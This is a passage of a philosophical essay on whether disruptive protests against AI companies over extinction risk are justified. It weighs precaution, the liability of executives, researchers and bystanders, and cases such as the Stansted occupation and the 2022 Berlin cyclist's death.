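AI campaigners use precaution mostly to argue about the burden of proof. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and controllably, and strong public support. Kaufmyn's demand for a guarantee of safety is similar.

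Under the usual rule, a company may go ahead until someone shows that its product is dangerous. Reversing the burden of proof means the company must first show that the product is safe. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses that this normally requires meeting some standard of proof, not absolute certainty. It also argues that the change gives companies a reason to investigate dangers they might otherwise prefer not to know about.

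How strict the reversal is depends on the standard of proof. Kaufmyn's guarantee may be impossible to give for any new technology. Broad scientific consensus is possible, but it could take a very long time to reach while researchers disagree as widely as they do now. Under a milder proposal, the two sides would share the burden. Opponents would have to produce some evidence of serious or irreversible harm, and developers would then have to provide safety information before getting approval. Many AI protesters could meet their share of the burden by citing the surveys of researchers.

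Reversing the burden of proof doesn't give protesters permission to enforce it. If a drug company can't show that a new medicine is safe, regulators should refuse to approve it, but a worried neighbour isn't allowed to padlock the factory. The Rio Declaration addresses states, and Steel sees the precautionary principle mainly as a way to justify regulation. Bermejo-Luque and Rodríguez-Alcázar likewise treat it as a principle for politics in *Justifying the Precautionary Principle as a political principle* (2023).

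Recent writers on AI assign the duty in much the same way. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that precaution is a general principle of international law. They think this principle and the human right to life together oblige states to regulate AI, even though scientists disagree about the risk of extinction. Klotz (2026) argues in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* that those who create generally intelligent machines have a duty of caution, because general intelligence may itself endanger the species that has it. He does not conclude that AI research should stop.

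If Druzin and colleagues are right, protesters can say that governments are failing in a legal duty, which is a stronger complaint than disliking a policy. That could make civil disobedience easier to defend as a way of drawing attention to the failure. But a state's duty to regulate a company doesn't by itself give other people a right to obstruct that company. The Wingspread statement also requires precautionary decisions to be open, informed and democratic, and to include the people they may affect. Neither a few activists who chain a door shut nor a company that builds a superintelligence without consulting anyone meets that requirement.

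Some defenders of precaution argue that the duty not to cause harm is weightier than the duty to do good, so harm from a dangerous technology counts for more than the benefits people lose when a government restricts it. Steel replies that regulation is also a government action, so any harm it causes falls under the weightier duty too. The reply applies equally to protesters. A protester who locks a door to prevent harm is also causing harm, and can't treat that as a mere failure to help.

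The philosopher David Resnik offers a version of the precautionary principle that private citizens could use more easily. He recommends reasonable measures against threats that are plausible and serious. A threat can be plausible in his sense if good scientific arguments support it, even if nobody can say how probable it is. That suits protesters who can't defend a probability but can explain how a superintelligence might escape control. But Resnik's criteria for a reasonable measure include that it is effective, proportional to the threat and worth its cost. Protesters who show that the threat is plausible and serious would still need evidence that blocking the door helps.

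## Can employees and executives of AI companies complain of the costs?

A courier delayed by a blockade has a clear complaint, because she has done nothing to endanger anyone. An executive who orders the training of a more powerful model may have a weaker one. If she is liable to the delay, it doesn't wrong her, and protesters need no extra margin of benefit to justify it. But she can be liable only if the company's work threatens to wrong other people. The extinction that protesters fear hasn't happened, so any wrong so far would have to lie in the risk itself.

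### Is there a right not to be put at risk?

Suppose a man puts one bullet in a revolver, spins the cylinder, points the gun at his sleeping neighbour and pulls the trigger. It doesn't fire, and the neighbour never finds out. In *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition*, Martin Smith (2024) observes that the neighbour has suffered no harm, yet the man seems to have violated his rights. No amount of enjoyment could justify what the man did, and a witness would have been justified in using force to stop him. This suggests that we have a right not to be exposed to a risk of harm by others.

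If the right covered every risk, we would infringe it constantly. Making toast has a tiny chance, perhaps one in billions, of starting a fire that kills the people next door. On the alternative high-risk view, the right covers only risks above some threshold. If the median researcher in the AI Impacts survey is correct that there is a 10 per cent chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment, AI companies would be infringing nearly everyone's rights, since that risk is above any plausible threshold. A single employee would probably not be infringing anyone's rights, because her own work might raise the probability by one in a billion or less.

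Smith gives a reason not to excuse her so easily. If the threshold is one in 500,000, and the man now picks his six-chamber revolver at random from 100,000, only one of which holds a bullet, his chance of killing his neighbour is one in 600,000. The high-risk view implies that he infringes no right, but his behaviour is still outrageous and a witness could still stop him by force.

Smith's solution is to distinguish two kinds of risk, one based on how probable the harm is and the other on how much explaining it would need. If the neighbour were shot, nobody would ask how it could have happened, because the bullet had to be in some chamber. If he died because someone made toast, we would want to know about the wiring, what caught fire and why nobody raised the alarm. Smith proposes that our right protects us from actions that could cause us harm needing no special explanation, however improbable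 that harm is.

If this is right, AI experts would need to argue about how much special explanation extinction would require, since two people could agree that its probability is 1 per cent and still disagree about that. Extinction would need little special explanation if training tends to give powerful systems aims that nobody chose and people usually can't control such systems. Building them would then resemble firing the revolver. It would be more like making toast if extinction would take a string of unrelated failures.

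Smith also discusses a man who can dump a toxic chemical in a pond, with a one in 1,000 chance of harming his neighbour, or in a river, with a one in a million chance of harming each of a million people. The high-risk view could favour the river, although the chance of harming somebody there is nearly two in three. Extinction doesn't raise this problem, since everyone faces the whole risk together. But with AI, many people each create a small part of the risk, as if thousands of them each poured a spoonful of the chemical into the same river.

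### Responsibility or blame?

Which employees and executives are liable depends on what makes a person liable. McMahan (2005) argues in *The Basis of Moral Liability to Defensive Killing* that people are liable if they are morally responsible for an unjust threat, even if they are not to blame for it. In his example, a woman who maintains her car well and drives carefully loses control because of a freak fault, and the car veers towards a pedestrian. She is liable to defensive force because she chose to drive a dangerous machine, knowing this put others at a small risk. A man whose phone a villain has secretly wired to a bomb is not liable, because making a call isn't the kind of act that endangers people.

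On a stricter view, people are liable only if they are culpable, meaning that they threatened others intentionally, recklessly or negligently, so the careful driver isn't liable either. The difference matters for AI employees who reasonably believe their work is safe, because they resemble the driver if they are wrong.

Burri (2020), in *Morally Permissible Risk Imposition and Liability to Defensive Harm*, compares a driver who is unknowingly about to kill someone with a homeowner who is about to flip a light switch that, through a series of freak coincidences, will kill his neighbour. Both would be astonished to learn what they were about to do. Burri argues that they differ because driving is permissible only if one takes certain precautions, such as learning to drive and slowing down in bad weather, whereas switching on a light requires no such precautions. Training a very powerful AI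 system, unlike greeting visitors at the developer's front desk, plausibly resembles driving in this respect, because a developer who skipped safety tests would be negligent.

But Burri doubts that the driver's choice is enough to make her liable. Suppose she drives because walking is painful for her, while the pedestrian enjoys walking and doesn't own a car. It then seems unfair to make her bear the whole cost of an accident. Burri thinks a choice to take risks supports liability only if

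- people have roughly equal opportunities;
- they could reasonably have avoided the risk;
- everyone knows that the risk-taker is expected to bear the cost;
- there are other moral reasons for making her bear it;
- people aren't all imposing similar risks on one another.

These conditions are seldom all met, so Burri leans towards requiring culpability. AI researchers meet some of the conditions better than drivers do. Most could probably find other well-paid work, and the public doesn't expose them to a similar danger in return. But nobody told them when they took the job that they would be expected to put up with blockades.

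Bazargan (2014) takes a position between these in *Killing Minimally Responsible Threats*, arguing that liability is a matter of degree. A person is liable to at most a fraction of the harm she threatens, equal to her share of responsibility for it. If the careful driver is 5 per cent responsible for the death she threatens, she is only as liable as someone fully responsible for threatening something like a broken wrist. The limit rises with the number of victims. Someone who carefully transports explosives and is 5 per cent responsible for an explosion that threatens 20 people is as liable as someone fully responsible for threatening one death.

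Some philosophers object that it is unfair to hold people liable when they have met all their moral obligations. In *Defensive Liability Without Culpability*, Bazargan (2016) answers with the case of a badly injured walker who breaks a window to get into an empty cabin for bandages. She acts permissibly, but she still has to pay for the window. This may be slightly unfair to her, but making the cabin's owner pay would be worse.

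Bazargan has in mind threats already under way, so to apply the limit to AI we also have to multiply by a probability. Suppose a researcher's work raises the probability of extinction by one in a trillion. With L at 8 × 10¹⁶ dollars, the expected harm is $80,000. If she is 5 per cent responsible for it, she could be liable to lose up to $4,000. Losing an afternoon worth $400 would be within the limit if her work raised the probability by at least one in ten trillion.

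The bar is so low because L is so large, as in the break-even calculation. But the limit is only a maximum. Like McMahan, Bazargan makes necessity part of liability. This rules out violence against AI employees, which would probably backfire. It is also a problem for blockades, because if a blockade doesn't lower the risk, not even the chief executive is liable to it.

### What may protesters interrupt?

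People often object to a protest because of where it takes place or whom it disturbs. Lim (2023) tries to explain these objections in *The Legitimate Targets of Political Resistance*. On this account, a person is liable if she contributes enough to an injustice and does so sufficiently by choice. Philosophers disagree about how high to set these two thresholds. A lax causal threshold would include anyone who makes some contribution, while a strict one would include only those we would single out as causes. The agency threshold could require only some choice, a voluntary choice, or blame.

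A liable person keeps her protection in some parts of her life. Lim considers activists who trespass at the home of an official who planned and carried out a policy of separating immigrant children from their parents. The official is liable, but his home life didn't cause the injustice, so the activists have chosen the wrong activity to disrupt. If he lived alone and ran the policy from his house, they could interrupt that work there. Lim also considers activists who stop a train that carries only employees of heavily polluting companies. Even if all the passengers are liable, taking a train doesn't cause the pollution any more than eating breakfast does.

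Walking into an office isn't harmful either, but locking researchers out can stop their work if they can't do it elsewhere. OpenAI's office was closed during the February 2025 sit-in, so Stop AI's chain interrupted little or no work. By Lim's test, the protesters aimed it badly. They might reply that the sit-in was mainly a message to the public. But Lim points out that activists could use this reason to justify burdening anybody, since stopping a commuter train also gets attention.

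According to Lim, poor aim is a moral reason against a protest, but an urgent danger or a very small burden can outweigh that reason.

Activists also don't always have to affect the injustice as a whole. Lim argues that stopping one killing in a genocide is good even if the genocide continues. Delaying AI research for an afternoon is different because it doesn't save a particular victim. Protesters could claim to have prevented a wrong that afternoon only if the research itself infringes people's right against risk. Otherwise, they have to show that the delay makes extinction less likely.

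### Six people at an AI company

Assume for now that the danger is real, that nothing justifies the company's work and that a protest would lower the risk. The table shows what six people could then be liable to if responsibility is enough for liability and protesters respect Lim's restriction on activities.

| | Lost afternoon | Lost income | Disruptive protest at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | Yes | Yes, possibly a lot | Hardly ever |
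| Capabilities researcher | Yes | Some | Hardly ever |
| Safety researcher | Only if her work raises the risk | Probably not | No |
| Receptionist | No | No | No |
| Contract guard | No | No | No |
| Shareholder | Seldom relevant | Lower returns, for a major investor | No |

The chief executive decides what the company builds and could decide otherwise. She can hardly claim that the danger was unforeseeable, since senior people at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a public statement about extinction in 2023. She passes strict versions of both thresholds, so she could be liable to lose money if a delayed product lowered the value of her shares. Protesters at her home could at most interrupt the harmful work she does there, and they could hardly do so without also disturbing her private life, her children and her neighbours. After the attack on Sam Altman in April 2026, a crowd at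 the door would also be frightening.

The capabilities researcher, who makes models more powerful, contributes much less. Bazargan holds that if twenty people agree to push a boulder onto someone, each is responsible for the whole harm, even if fewer people could have moved it. If they contribute independently and no one's contribution makes a difference, each is responsible only for her own contribution. Researchers at one company work together, but to build a model rather than to kill anyone. The researcher's responsibility therefore probably lies somewhere between her own contribution and the company's, which seems enough that she can't complain of losing an afternoon and perhaps some income.

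Safety researchers, who test models or look for ways to control them, are harder to judge. If their work makes a catastrophe less likely, they are not part of the threat, and locking them out could increase the danger. Some critics might say that safety work mainly helps companies release dangerous models sooner. If so, safety researchers could be liable to lose an afternoon of work, but they would find the harm much harder to foresee than colleagues who make the models more powerful.

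The receptionist is a bystander. She helps to keep the company going, but so do its electricity supplier and the café where the researchers buy lunch. The guard is a slightly harder case because he may physically stop protesters. Lim thinks that people responsible for an injustice are not permitted to fight off those who are stopping it, and one might extend this to anyone who guards them. But a contract guard may not have chosen this client, and he may be unable to find another job that pays as well. Salaried researchers would probably still be paid for a lost afternoon, but a guard on an hourly contract might not.

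Shareholders are further from the danger, but that doesn't fully excuse them. McMahan argues that an official who supplied the legal arguments for a policy of torture is liable to defensive harm, even though someone else carries out the torture. A major investor who pays for a company's computers could be liable in a similar way, and losing some of the profit from them is a fitting cost. This is much harder to argue for someone who owns a few shares through a pension fund and may not know it.

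### Can employees defend themselves?

An employee could say that someone else would do her job if she left, but a getaway driver could say the same. She might do better to point to her intentions. Many people work on AI because they hope it will cure diseases or make everyone richer. McMahan considers an ambulance driver who loses control on the way to an accident and is about to hit a pedestrian. The driver has a better reason for driving than someone going to the cinema, but killing the pedestrian still isn't justifiable. If his purpose exempted him from liability, we would have to decide whether the same was true of a parent taking a child to the doctor, an owner taking a sick dog to the vet and a philosopher going to a conference. McMahan sees no principled place to draw the line. Good intentions can make an employee less culpable, and so reduce what she is liable to, but they don't exempt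 her.

She has a stronger defence if she believes that her work lowers the risk, for example because a less careful company would otherwise take the lead. If she is right, she poses no threat on balance, and blocking her makes everyone less safe. If her belief is false but reasonable, she is liable on McMahan's view, like the careful driver, liable to only a small part of the harm on Bazargan's view, and not liable at all if liability requires culpability. An employee whose salary and shares depend on this belief should check it against what outsiders think before she calls it reasonable.

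An AI company employee's work might endanger people but have benefits large enough to justify it. McMahan describes a bomber pilot in a just war who will destroy a military target and unavoidably kill civilians in a neutral country next door. Because the pilot acts justifiably, he isn't liable to attack. McMahan thinks the civilians may still shoot him down to save themselves, while other people must stay neutral. Extinction would kill AI protesters too, so on this view they might be allowed to resist even justified AI development. But they would then be imposing costs on people who aren't liable to bear them, and those people could resist in turn. The civilians also face almost certain death, which shooting down the pilot will prevent. A blockade that barely changes the odds of extinction is much harder to justify.

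Suppose an employee signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter in July 2026 because she wants AI companies to slow down together. Her signature makes it hard to claim that she couldn't foresee any danger, but it is also an attempt to reduce that danger, which makes her less culpable. She could add that quitting alone would achieve little, while a joint slowdown might achieve a lot. That is a fair reason to stay and argue, but it doesn't explain why she should spend the rest of the week making models more capable, which still adds to the danger. Protesters have a practical reason to leave her alone, since she may be able to persuade colleagues who would never listen to Stop AI.

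### Direct action as defence of others

Protesters might do better to argue that the company is liable, whatever we think of its staff. In *Should We Blow Up a Pipeline?*, Arridge (2023) makes a similar argument about climate change. If a man is about to break your arm, you may break his finger to stop him, and someone else may do it for you. Arridge claims that large oil companies are also culpable aggressors, because they have known for decades that their products do great harm and they lobbied against laws that would have promoted alternatives. Arridge concludes that destroying their property can count as defending the victims, if it is effective and proportionate. A sit-in that destroys nothing should be easier to defend on the same grounds.

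Some of this applies to AI. A company that avoided finding out how dangerous its models were couldn't plead ignorance, because it would be to blame for not knowing. Arridge also replies to the defence that competition leaves companies little choice, arguing that companies powerful enough to shape the rules of their industry are partly responsible for the pressure they are under. An AI company that had lobbied against industry-wide safety rules could hardly complain that its rivals were forcing it to hurry.

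The argument is harder to make about AI because the danger is in dispute. Sabotaging an unattended machine also mostly harms its owner, whereas a blockade keeps out receptionists and guards as well.

*Eco-sabotage as Defensive Activism* (Manson 2024) sets stricter conditions for such acts in a democracy. One of its examples is a sabotage campaign against the Dakota Access oil pipeline, for which Jessica Reznicek and Ruby Montoya claimed responsibility in 2017. They burned construction machinery and damaged the pipe. According to an activist group, they did about $6 million of damage and delayed the oil by two months. Courts sentenced Reznicek to eight years in prison and Montoya to six.

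Manson compares destroying property in such cases to destroying an attacker's weapon, and excludes attacks on people. The saboteurs must also appeal to a value that other citizens can't reasonably reject, because forcing a private moral view on them is objectionable. The right to life is such a value, so AI protesters easily meet this condition. Their opponents agree that killing everyone would be terrible, but disagree about whether AI will do it, and a shared value can't settle that disagreement.

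Manson's other main condition is a reasonable chance of success, since "Futile defense is no defense at all." Stopping oil for two months does little about climate change, and Manson suggests judging such acts as necessary parts of a promising long-term strategy. Still, Reznicek and Montoya could say they had delayed the activity they opposed, while Stop AI could not say this about its chain on a closed office.

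### If there was never any danger

Suppose advanced AI was always going to be safe, though nobody could have known this when Stop AI chained the door. McMahan discusses a villain who points a gun at you and starts to pull the trigger. You both reasonably think the gun is loaded, so you kill him first, but it is empty. One response is that he wasn't liable to be killed, because he posed no threat, so the killing was unjustified but you are completely excused. Another is that he wasn't liable, but your reasonable belief justified killing him. McMahan is drawn to a third response, that the villain's culpable attempt to kill you made him liable. On this view, killing him was still unjustified because it was pointless, but it may not have wronged him.

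If only a real threat makes people liable, the executive and the researchers at a harmless AI company were never liable. Lim's account also depends on the facts, not on what activists reasonably believed. If the company was harmless, the blockade would therefore have wronged everyone it burdened, and the protesters would have an excuse at best.

If culpable attempts count too, the executive might be liable even if her product is in fact harmless. Suppose she thought there was a 10 per cent chance that it would kill everyone, and went ahead for the money. She wasn't trying to kill anyone, but she resembles someone who plays Russian roulette on a stranger with a gun he doesn't know is empty. A rival who did the same work but reasonably thought it safe would not be liable. Awkwardly, an executive would then expose herself to protest by taking the danger seriously, and those who never looked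 into it would be better off unless we also blamed them for not looking.

Smith's right against risk could support a similar conclusion, whatever the executive believed. He prefers to understand probability in terms of the available evidence. If the evidence at the time supported a substantial risk, the company may have infringed people's rights even if its product was harmless all along.

Which of these views is right greatly affects how protesters should treat an executive today. If she is liable only when the danger is real, and there is a 10 per cent chance that it is, her lost hour needs nearly as much justification as the courier's. If knowingly taking a 10 per cent risk is enough to make her liable, her lost hour needs no extra margin of justification.

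Protesters could themselves become liable to defensive force if the danger was never real. In one of Bazargan's examples, a woman opens her door to a man who looks exactly like a serial killer on the run but is really the killer's harmless twin, and she is about to shoot him. Her mistake is reasonable, but she knows that she might be shooting an innocent person, so she is liable to some defensive force. Protesters who chain the door of a harmless company are in a similar position, though their victims have far less at stake. Even if the protesters' fear was reasonable, the police would not wrong them by cutting the chain and carrying them away.

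## What do protesters owe to bystanders?

An AI executive may have little right to complain about a blockade if her company's work is as dangerous as the protesters fear. But people who happen to be near the door have done nothing that makes them liable. At an office, they include cleaners, couriers, visitors and the building's other tenants. A road blockade can hold up thousands of commuters and delay ambulances for patients miles away. The table ranks what these people could lose, from least to most serious.

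| Loss | Who might suffer it | Can money make up for it? |
|---|---|---|
| A detour or a short wait | Passers-by, commuters | There is hardly anything to make up for |
| Lost pay or business | Couriers, hourly workers, other tenants | Yes |
| Missing something that won't happen again | Someone on the way to an exam or a funeral | Only partly |
| Being shut in, or shut out of one's home | Tenants, residents | Only partly |
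| Late medical treatment | Patients | Often not |
| Injury or death | Patients, people behind a locked exit in a fire | No |

Some of the inconvenience that protests cause may need no justification. Temi Ogunye, in Justice Everywhere's *Is disruptive climate activism morally controversial?*, points out that a strong candidate who applies for a job inconveniences all the other applicants, yet owes them no explanation. On this view, inconvenience needs justifying only when it threatens an interest important enough for a right to protect it. A march that sends you round the block doesn't wrong you, since you have no right to the quickest route home, but an occupation that shuts you out of your home for days needs a justification because it threatens your right to reasonable access.

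A 20-minute delay is harder to judge. For most drivers it is much like a detour, but a courier paid per delivery loses income, and for a woman in labour it could be dangerous. Protesters on a busy road can't know who is in the queue. If one driver in 1,000 is on an urgent medical journey, a queue of 1,000 cars has about a 63 per cent chance of including at least one.

### Are bystanders' losses a side effect or a means?

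According to the doctrine of double effect, a good enough cause can sometimes justify harming innocent people if the harm is a foreseen side effect, but not if the agent intends it. 200 Proof Liberals' blog post *Violent protest and harmful intent* (2020) applies the doctrine to protests against racial injustice. Suppose protesters are entitled to throw stones at the police, and in doing so they damage neighbours' property. That damage is a side effect, and the cause may be important enough to justify it. But if they then burn residents' property to make their point, they intend the damage, and the cause doesn't justify it.

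One way to tell which description fits a blockade is to ask whether it would still work if the bystanders escaped the harm. Suppose activists block a lobby to keep an AI company's researchers from their desks, and a courier for another tenant finds a side door. The protest is just as effective, so any delay to the courier would have been a side effect. Now suppose activists sit down on a motorway and every driver finds an equally quick way round. With no traffic jam and probably not much news coverage, the protest has largely failed, because it depended on delaying the drivers.

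Bamford (2023) observes in *Can Climate Civil Disobedience be Justified?* that obstructing polluters directly rarely attracts much public attention, so climate campaigners have turned to actions that inconvenience the public, such as blocking roads. Lai (2024) concludes in *Sit-ins, Blockades, and Lock-ons* that protesters who block roads appear to use road users as a means of pressuring the government, and that this may wrong the road users even if the protest is justified overall.

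Activists could say that they intend only the attention and would be glad if nobody were late, but this is a weak defence if the attention comes from people being late. A kidnapper could likewise say that he wanted only the ransom and had nothing against the hostage. Some road protests, such as large marches, have a better defence. The marchers take up a street because they need somewhere to walk, and they would make their point just as well without traffic.

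A real blockade can delay people for more than one reason. When protesters blocked the street outside Palantir's office in 2025, anyone held up could have been a target, a side effect or part of the spectacle. Stop AI's protest at OpenAI's closed office in February 2025 didn't depend on delaying any bystander, since a photograph of people sitting in front of a chained door is equally effective if nobody wants to come in.

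How much good a protest must do depends on whether it harms bystanders as a means or as a side effect. The multiplier of 100 in the lesser-evil test was meant for harm used as a means. For side effects, McMahan's air strike shows only that the multiplier must be above 2, so we will assume 3. Suppose a lobby blockade costs bystanders $50,000 as a side effect, and a road blockade costs them the same amount as a means. The lobby blockade then needs an expected benefit of $150,000, and the road blockade needs $5 million. A protester who expects $3.2 million of benefit from either could justify only the lobby blockade.

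Bystanders do not lose their innocence merely by benefiting from the system. 200 Proof Liberals argues that if they did, violence would be justified against anyone who lives in a society with the problem in question. Likewise, a commuter who has asked a chatbot for a recipe is not a fair target for people who fear superintelligence.

### The passengers at Stansted

In 2008 nearly 60 volunteers from Plane Stupid, a group opposed to airport expansion, shut down Stansted Airport, north-east of London. The occupation caused 56 flights to be cancelled. The Independent's *Middle-class militants with gift for headline-grabbing stunts* said that air passengers were now "a legitimate target for protesters".

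The philosopher Piero Moraro thinks a protest like this can respect the people it obstructs. In *Respecting Autonomy Through the Use of Force* (2014), he argues that protesters who use physical force to address fellow citizens don't thereby deny that those citizens can think for themselves, and can even help some of them do so. The passengers at Stansted couldn't board their planes, but nobody forced them to change their minds about climate change. Moraro distinguishes ordinary choices, such as whether to board a plane, from "essential" ones, which express a person's values and the kind of society she wants. The protest blocked an ordinary choice, but if it made passengers think harder about climate policy, it also improved an essential one and so may have left them more autonomous overall.

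Lai and Lim (2023), in *Environmental Activism and the Fairness of Costs Argument for Uncivil Disobedience*, reply that a journey can matter a lot to a traveller even if it reveals little about her values. Telling her that she is now better informed doesn't explain why she should be the one to suffer, there and then. This seems right, because someone whose flight to see a dying parent is disrupted loses something that information about aviation can't replace, and a leaflet would have informed her just as well.

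Moraro's argument also depends on the accuracy of the protesters' message. A protest that told commuters what the AI Impacts survey found would help them think about AI policy. Stop AI's claim that human-level AI is over 99 per cent likely to cause extinction would leave many of them with a less accurate picture of expert opinion than they had before.

### Who should share the burden?

Lai and Lim think fairness gives a better reply to the passengers. They start from Rawls's view that citizens should obey some unjust laws, because no legislature can avoid passing a few and a society needs its members' trust to function. This holds only if the burdens stay within limits and don't always fall on the same minority. Lai and Lim argue that if fairness can require people to put up with an unjust law, it can also require them to put up with some of the trouble of getting rid of it, which is usually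 a much smaller burden. A protest doesn't have to end the injustice to succeed, but it should at least improve policy or raise awareness in a way that prepares for change.

This general duty covers burdens that nobody in particular is responsible for. Often, though, particular people are responsible because they designed an unfair arrangement, exploit it or keep it going. Lai and Lim think such people should bear the burdens of resistance first. In 2019, Extinction Rebellion activists climbed onto a train at Canning Town in east London and stranded commuters who, because they used public transport, were among those least responsible for climate change. Commuters like these can complain that they are bearing a burden that should fairly fall on someone else. If climate change already threatens them more than most, the protest adds a second disadvantage. By contrast, activists in Queensland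 locked themselves to drill rigs and blocked coal trains, so the burden fell mainly on the mining company Adani and its business partners.

By this standard, an AI company's entrance is a better place for a protest than a road. But repeated blockades of one office building burden the same receptionists, guards and neighbouring businesses every time, which is how a persistent minority arises. A road blockade burdens a fairly random set of drivers, most of them once. A dentist on the building's second floor who loses every Monday morning has a much stronger complaint than a driver who loses 20 minutes in a year.

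The argument is also harder to use when the injustice itself is in dispute. Lai and Lim can largely take the harm done by coal for granted, but a courier may sincerely believe that AI poses no risk of catastrophe, and fairness can't require her to share the burden of tackling a danger that doesn't exist.

The dispute matters even more for their most radical conclusion. They propose to discount each person's losses according to her responsibility for the injustice, and then to choose the protest with the lowest discounted cost. This can favour sabotaging a responsible company over inconveniencing the public, even as a first resort. Suppose a road blockade would cost commuters $10,000, and sabotage would cost an AI company $100,000. If the company is responsible for a grave injustice and its losses count at 5 per cent, the sabotage has a discounted cost of only $5,000. But if there is only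 a 10 per cent chance that the company is doing anything unjust, the average weight on its losses is

(0.1 × 0.05) + (0.9 × 1) = 0.905

and the discounted cost rises to $90,500, far more than the commuters' loss. Lai and Lim also allow that other considerations may outweigh fairness. Their argument therefore gives AI protesters a good reason to spare bystanders, but only a weak one to do more damage to companies.

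### Do bystanders get their money's worth?

Protesters can also tell a commuter that she gets something in return, since the catastrophe would kill her too. This is true, but the benefit is tiny. Suppose she loses 20 minutes, worth $10 to her, and her life is valued at the usual $10 million. The protest repays her only if it lowers her risk of death by

10 ÷ 10,000,000 = 10⁻⁶

or one in a million. If the probability of extinction is 10 per cent, the protest has to remove one part in 100,000 of the danger. If the probability is 0.01 per cent, it has to remove one part in 100. If it is below one in a million, no protest could repay her.

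The imaginary $50,000 blockade broke even for humanity as a whole at one in 1.6 trillion. The same kind of calculation gives the commuter a figure 1.6 million times higher, because she receives only one of the eight billion small gains that make up humanity's benefit but bears far more than one eight-billionth of the cost.

The slightly optimistic protester expected her blockade to lower the risk by one in 10 billion. That reduction is worth a tenth of a cent to the commuter, or four-tenths of a cent if she values the lives of her husband and two children as much as her own. Either amount is far less than the $10 the blockade costs her.

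The commuter may also care about strangers. On the same estimate, the blockade is worth $8 million to humanity, so if a stranger's life matters to her even one 800,000th as much as her own, the blockade should be worth more than $10 to her. Many commuters probably care about strangers at least that much. A protester who tells them that they benefit could therefore be right if that means the blockade serves their values, though almost certainly not if it means their self-interest.

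However, giving up $10 for the sake of strangers is a donation, and people normally decide for themselves what to donate. The commuter may prefer to give her $10 to something else, or she may think that the blockade will backfire and that her $10 will go towards slightly raising her own risk of death.

### Consent and compensation

Protesters don't ask commuters for consent before a blockade, and few commuters would give it. But commuters might accept a general rule allowing occasional short, disruptive protests, because they might want to use it themselves one day. The rule would have to cover protests for causes they dislike, such as a sit-in by people who want AI developed faster. Lai and Lim describe a similar view, on which citizens have a right to civil disobedience even for mistaken causes, because civil disobedience limits the burdens that protesters can impose. No comparable right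 covers more destructive acts. For example, we wouldn't accept that people who wrongly think solar panels are dangerous have a right to wreck solar farms.

This suggests that protests against a disputed danger should impose only burdens that bystanders could reasonably tolerate from protesters who were wrong, since bystanders can't check whether the protesters are right about AI. A single twenty-minute delay probably meets that standard, but losing a week's pay does not.

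Bystanders may owe protesters something too. Lai considers the idea that people have a duty to listen to good-faith protests against injustice and to respond, for example in how they vote. It isn't obvious that this duty would require them to put up with being stuck in traffic. Lai also doubts that protesters can demand much more from a public that already agrees with them, and cites a survey in which 80 per cent of Australians supported local government action on climate change. AI protesters face the same difficulty if, as one poll found, 83 per cent of Americans already want AI regulated or slowed down.

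If protesters impose a loss that a bystander had a right not to bear, they may owe the bystander compensation even when the protest was justified. Many people think the engineer who diverts the trolley owes compensation in the same way. The imaginary blockade cost 300 people $100 each, so repaying them would cost $30,000, or about $860 for each of 35 protesters. A group could at least offer to cover wages and missed deliveries for people who lost a substantial amount. But it could never trace everyone, and offering money doesn't give anyone permission to impose the loss, just as being willing to pay for a stranger's window doesn't entitle you to break it.

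In principle the beneficiaries could pay. If all eight billion people split the $50,000, each would contribute less than a thousandth of a cent and, on the slightly optimistic estimate, receive a benefit worth a tenth of a cent. Everyone would gain, including the commuter. Her loss is unfair mainly because it falls on her and a few hundred others, with no fund to spread it.

Compensation also stops working further down the table of losses. A protester can repay a courier's morning but not a patient's life.

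### The cyclist in Berlin

On 31 October 2022, Sandra Umann, 44, was cycling to work in Berlin when she collided with a cement mixer and became trapped under it. Elsewhere in the city, two members of the climate group Last Generation had glued themselves to a sign above the motorway, forcing part of the road to close. A vehicle carrying special rescue equipment got stuck in traffic on its way to her. Her death was announced that Friday, and her twin sister criticised the group, according to The Guardian's *Death of cyclist in Berlin provokes debate over road protests* (2022).

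Many people drew conclusions before investigators did. One Berlin activist wrote on Twitter, "This is a climate battle, not a climate cuddle", but later deleted the post and apologised. DW's *German minister urges clampdown on illegal climate protests* reports that the interior minister, Nancy Faeser, mentioned the incident while arguing that crimes that endanger others go beyond every limit of legitimate protest. Yet the fire brigade could not conclusively blame the protesters for the delay. Last Generation said it could not rule out that its traffic jam had caused the delay, according to The Irish Times' *Paramedics struggle to reach injured cyclist after climate activists glue themselves* (2022).

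Prosecutors later found that the blockade had delayed the vehicle by eight minutes, but that this did not affect whether Umann survived. The Independent's *Prosecutors: German climate demo didn't cause cyclist death* reports that a doctor had already decided against using the vehicle's equipment because it would probably have made her condition worse. An autopsy found that nobody could have saved her. Prosecutors charged the two activists with coercion and resisting officers, but not with anything related to her injury or death.

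The protest therefore delayed the emergency vehicle but did not cause the woman's death. The activists still took a risk with other people's lives. When they climbed up to the sign, they couldn't know that the only emergency vehicle reported as delayed would turn out not to be needed. With a different injury, eight minutes might have mattered. Roadworks and marathons also delay ambulances, but their organisers usually tell the emergency services where and when to expect disruption.

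A column in The Berliner defended Last Generation by arguing that the group always leaves a corridor for emergency vehicles at its blockades, and that drivers in the queue had failed to form the corridor German law requires of them. The column cites the German Red Cross for the claim that drivers fail to do so in 80 per cent of traffic jams. Drivers therefore deserve some of the blame, but protesters can predict this failure, and a gap between the people sitting at the front does not help an ambulance stuck half a mile back.

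Other allegations are less well documented. The Berlin Spectator article *Barbara Slowik* repeats a report by the tabloid B.Z. that a blockade at Frankfurter Tor slowed a specialised stroke ambulance and forced its driver to use the pavement and a grass strip. If accurate, the report is evidence of a dangerous delay but not of an injury.

Courts can treat the delay itself as a wrong, even if nobody is hurt. In 2022 six people from the group Renovate Switzerland blocked the Mont-Blanc bridge in Geneva. Switzerland's highest court, the Bundesgericht, upheld one participant's conviction for coercion and disrupting public traffic, and ruled that the conviction was compatible with freedom of assembly and expression (*Blockade der Mont-Blanc-Brücke in Genf*, 2025). A Berlin court, the Amtsgericht Tiergarten, was milder. It fined a woman 150 euros under the law on assemblies after she and nine other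 members of Last Generation sat across all four lanes of a road.

### Limits that protect bystanders

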